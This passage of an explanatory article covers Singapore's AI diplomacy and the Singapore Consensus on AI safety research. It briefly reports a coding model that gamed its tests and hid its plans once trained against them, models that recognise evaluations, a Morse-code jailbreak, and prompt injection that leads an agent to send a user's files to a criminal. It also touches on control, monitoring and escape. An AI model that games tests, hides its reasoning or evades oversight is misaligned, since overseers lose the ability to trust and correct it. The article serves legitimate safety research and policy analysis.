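Teo argues for Singapore's involvement by comparing AI to aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, she says, but it could not run a thriving air hub without caring how safely others build, maintain and direct aircraft. Singapore also has experience bringing countries together. It convenes the Forum of Small States, a group of about 108 members at the United Nations, and it worked with Rwanda to write an AI playbook for small states.

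Some evidence suggests that this works with the great powers too. The United States and China both discuss AI governance with Singapore, and the 2025 conference that led to the Singapore Consensus brought American and Chinese researchers into the same discussions. In May 2026, Teo attended a roundtable on AI between ASEAN ministers and the United States, held alongside a Singapore technology summit, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners*.

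But in its dealings with governments, Singapore mostly works with the United States and China separately. It tests models in a network that includes the United States but not China. In December 2025 it joined the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding American-led statement on technology and economic security. Singapore sent Chng Kai Fong to the summit in Washington (MDDI, 2025). Fortune (2025) lists Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Israel as the other countries in the agreement.

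China could have seen this as Singapore choosing a side, but three days after the Washington summit, the two countries exchanged 27 agreements in Chongqing, a record for their annual meeting. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said there that Singapore wanted to do business with both powers and explained itself to both "in the same way", according to *DPM Gan Kim Yong at the Q&A Segment for the Media Wrap-up* (Prime Minister's Office, Singapore, 2025). Singapore has therefore kept its access to both, which is useful to a convener but falls well short of getting the two to accept common limits.

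The more serious objection is that meetings and joint tests don't constrain the countries and companies that build the most capable models. A developer could ignore everything the network has published without breaking any of the agreements described here. The airport comparison supports this objection. In 2019, after two crashes, Singapore suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights into and out of the country. It could do this without controlling Boeing because it controlled access to its own airports. Singapore has no comparable regime for frontier AI models, and a downloadable model would be much harder to keep out than an aircraft.

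Teo replies that badly targeted rules would give citizens "a false promise" of protection. The joint tests partly support her, because a law that relied on AI judges would repeat their mistakes. But better testing methods restrain a developer only if someone with legal power uses them. The European Commission has that power because it enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and its AI Office took part in the agent test. Singapore's best chance of influencing a frontier company may therefore be to help develop tests that the Commission later requires.

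## What does the Singapore Consensus ask AI safety researchers to do?

The joint tests by the AI safety institutes ran into unsolved problems, such as agents that seem to notice when someone is testing them. The Singapore Consensus, which scientists from rival countries and companies drew up together, lists problems of this kind. It asks researchers to find better ways to measure the dangers of AI, to build systems that behave as intended, and to keep control of those systems once people are using them. It covers technical research but not policy research.

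### How the 2025 text came about

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 for a new edition of the Singapore Conference on AI. Many researchers were already in the city that week for the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Leong had presented the 2023 edition of the Singapore conference to officials as part of the state's "defensive" work.

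*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They started from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence that Bengio chairs and 33 governments backed, and from research agendas already published by companies, institutes and academics. The participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times. The paper was out by 8 May 2025, when Singapore's AI safety institute described it as a "living document" in a short notice, also titled *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2025).

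The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean safety institutes. Nobody from the American institute is listed. All of them took part as individuals, so their employers aren't committed to anything in the document. The contributors themselves may not accept every sentence, because the writers were looking for points of broad agreement.

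Leong is not a named contributor, but two officials from his ministry, Andrea Phua and He Ruimin, are. Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred of IMDA, the ministry's agency, were among the five people who coordinated the writing, so IMDA helped shape the text as well as the event. As permanent secretary, Leong may well have approved a meeting of this size, but that would not make him an author of its conclusions.

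### Measuring the danger

Risk assessment means working out how bad a harm could be and how likely it is. Testers can easily miss something. One AI system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful ability. They want researchers to find more reliable ways to trigger such abilities, and efficient ways to infer that a model has one even when testers fail to trigger it.

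The Singapore Consensus also calls for better measurement. A model may do well on a test because it has learned how tests work, or do well in the laboratory and badly in ordinary use. When tests are imprecise, even a careful company has to stop well short of the point of danger to be sure of not reaching it. More precise tests would let it work with a smaller safety margin.

Outside auditors need deep access to a model, but the company fears they might copy it. The auditors don't want the company to know the test questions, since it could train the model to pass. Song and colleagues would ideally like "double-blind" testing, in which the auditor can't read the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the company can't see which tests the auditor runs. They believe secure auditing is technically possible, but engineers still have to build efficient systems for it and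 decide how much access each kind of test requires.

Some of this research concerns loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and people have no clear way of regaining it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree widely about whether this could happen within the next several years. They treat the disagreement as a reason to gather evidence, which seems right, since both sceptics and pessimists should want to know whether a model will resist being switched off.

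### Building systems that behave as intended

A developer first has to specify what it wants from a system, which is difficult. In one documented case, an AI system looked for weaknesses in the way its programming work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" and then passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them and kept cheating. One line of research tries to avoid this by having the AI treat its user's goal as uncertain and keep learning about it, so that it has less reason to chase a fixed score.

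Open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, pose another problem. A developer can teach such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Song and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of retraining on harmful data often undo the best available protections.

Researchers could also limit what they build. Song and colleagues distinguish a system's autonomy, its generality and its intelligence in a particular field. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one task but neither general nor autonomous. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but not general or especially intelligent. Both are easy to control. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control, so Song and colleagues suggest research on useful systems that lack at least one. This may be their hardest suggestion to carry out, because companies have strong commercial reasons to want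 all three.

The remaining research is about AI systems after their release. It includes ways to watch a system for signs of trouble, stop it and hand its decisions to a person, as well as tools for tracing AI-generated material and identifying agents online. A more speculative part deals with systems that are cleverer than their human overseers and may try to escape supervision. Researchers might use weaker but more trustworthy AI to watch them, though Song and colleagues admit that some of these methods might fail with superhuman systems.

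### Why rivals might share safety research

Companies and countries usually guard their AI research because it gives them an advantage. Song and colleagues argue that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", which developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors. They point out that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information.

The Singapore Consensus gives reporting serious incidents as one example. Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and a Chinese company's agent reads the page and sends its user's private files to the criminal. If the company reports this, its American competitors can check their own agents for the same weakness, and the company can learn from their failures in return. It has to explain the attack and what the agent did, but not how it trained the model. The company also gains if other companies'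 agents fail less often, because one notorious case could put customers off agents altogether.

Each company might do best by keeping quiet while all the others report. A report could also help attackers if it came out before everyone had repaired the weakness. So the companies would need rules about who must report what, and when.

The argument draws on Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that cooperation might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or enable sabotage. They think these dangers are fairly small for shared procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and for research on how to verify claims about AI systems. Joint testing and shared infrastructure are riskier. For example, two countries could hardly study how AI might attack their digital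 infrastructure without revealing a good deal about that infrastructure to each other.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. This precedent is encouraging, but the paper by Bucknall and colleagues isn't independent support for the Consensus, because Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

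### The 2026 edition

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, nearly seven weeks after Leong left the ministry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. The Chinese contributors in 2025 came mainly from universities and research institutes, but in 2026 they also included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. This matters because companies would have to do much of the sharing. Lee joined the steering committee, and IMDA staff again helped to coordinate the writing.

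The biggest structural change is the addition of a fourth research area, societal resilience, which had a single paragraph in 2025. Bengio and colleagues say the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough, so they want research on limiting the damage when safeguards fail. For instance, if someone learns from a model how to make a dangerous virus, a company that sells synthetic DNA could still refuse to fill the person's order. If AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in software, engineers will need faster ways to repair them, especially in critical services.

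A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its current task requires, so an agent that books flights cannot delete the user's files. Another principle is that people must be able to stop an agent through controls it can't tamper with. Singaporean and Chinese guidance both recommend limiting agents' permissions, which supports the idea that shared procedures are a good place for rivals to start cooperating.

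An agent's most serious or irreversible actions should require human approval, but Anthropic and Perplexity both warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without paying attention. Companies therefore need to find out which actions justify interrupting a person.

The companion report's controls are for agents that malfunction or that somebody has hijacked or misused. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves an important gap, because the controls do not address an agent that works exactly as designed but pursues the wrong goals. The main report does call for research on such systems, and it treats their ability to recognise tests as an existing problem. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised its tests so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned.

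Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the ability. A company can add new filters to a chatbot on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. They do not propose banning open-weight models, because these models also spread power more widely and help safety researchers.

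The most promising protection seems to be leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment, developers filtered out text about biological hazards, and the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning it later as models with protections added after initial training. Methods for making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have worked less well. The best now withstand several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which still takes a determined attacker little effort.

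### Does agreement on a list change anything?

The clearest uses of the Consensus so far come from Singapore's own officials. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the IMDA representatives offered it to other governments as a research roadmap and a common language, and suggested that ASEAN countries could use it to coordinate research and regulation. At the 2026 meeting, Teo (2026) said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions with the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Among researchers, the most visible result is the second edition, which is evidence of continued interest but doesn't show that a laboratory or funder has changed its plans.

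One objection is that the list provides no funding and obliges nobody to act. Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for research the Consensus had prioritised, but did not name the donors or the sums. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination, in which parties recognise common goals and may pursue them separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. By these definitions, the Consensus is mostly coordination, while the safety institutes' joint tests are collaboration.

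Bengio and colleagues admit that they do not all agree on how to rank the research. The 2026 edition identifies urgent problems in areas such as cyberattacks and child safety, but a funder who could afford only one project would still have to choose among dozens.

The Singapore Conference on AI's organisers argue in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that people need to agree broadly on which research is valuable before they can direct effort towards it. This is convincing for problems that nobody can yet solve. For example, a government can't sensibly require companies to make open-weight models tamper-proof, because no reliable method exists.

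The case for more research is much less convincing where the methods already exist. Bengio and colleagues write that the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. They add that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives were too weak. More research will do little to prevent failures like these. Bengio and colleagues call for stronger incentives and accountability, but leave governments to decide what form these should take.
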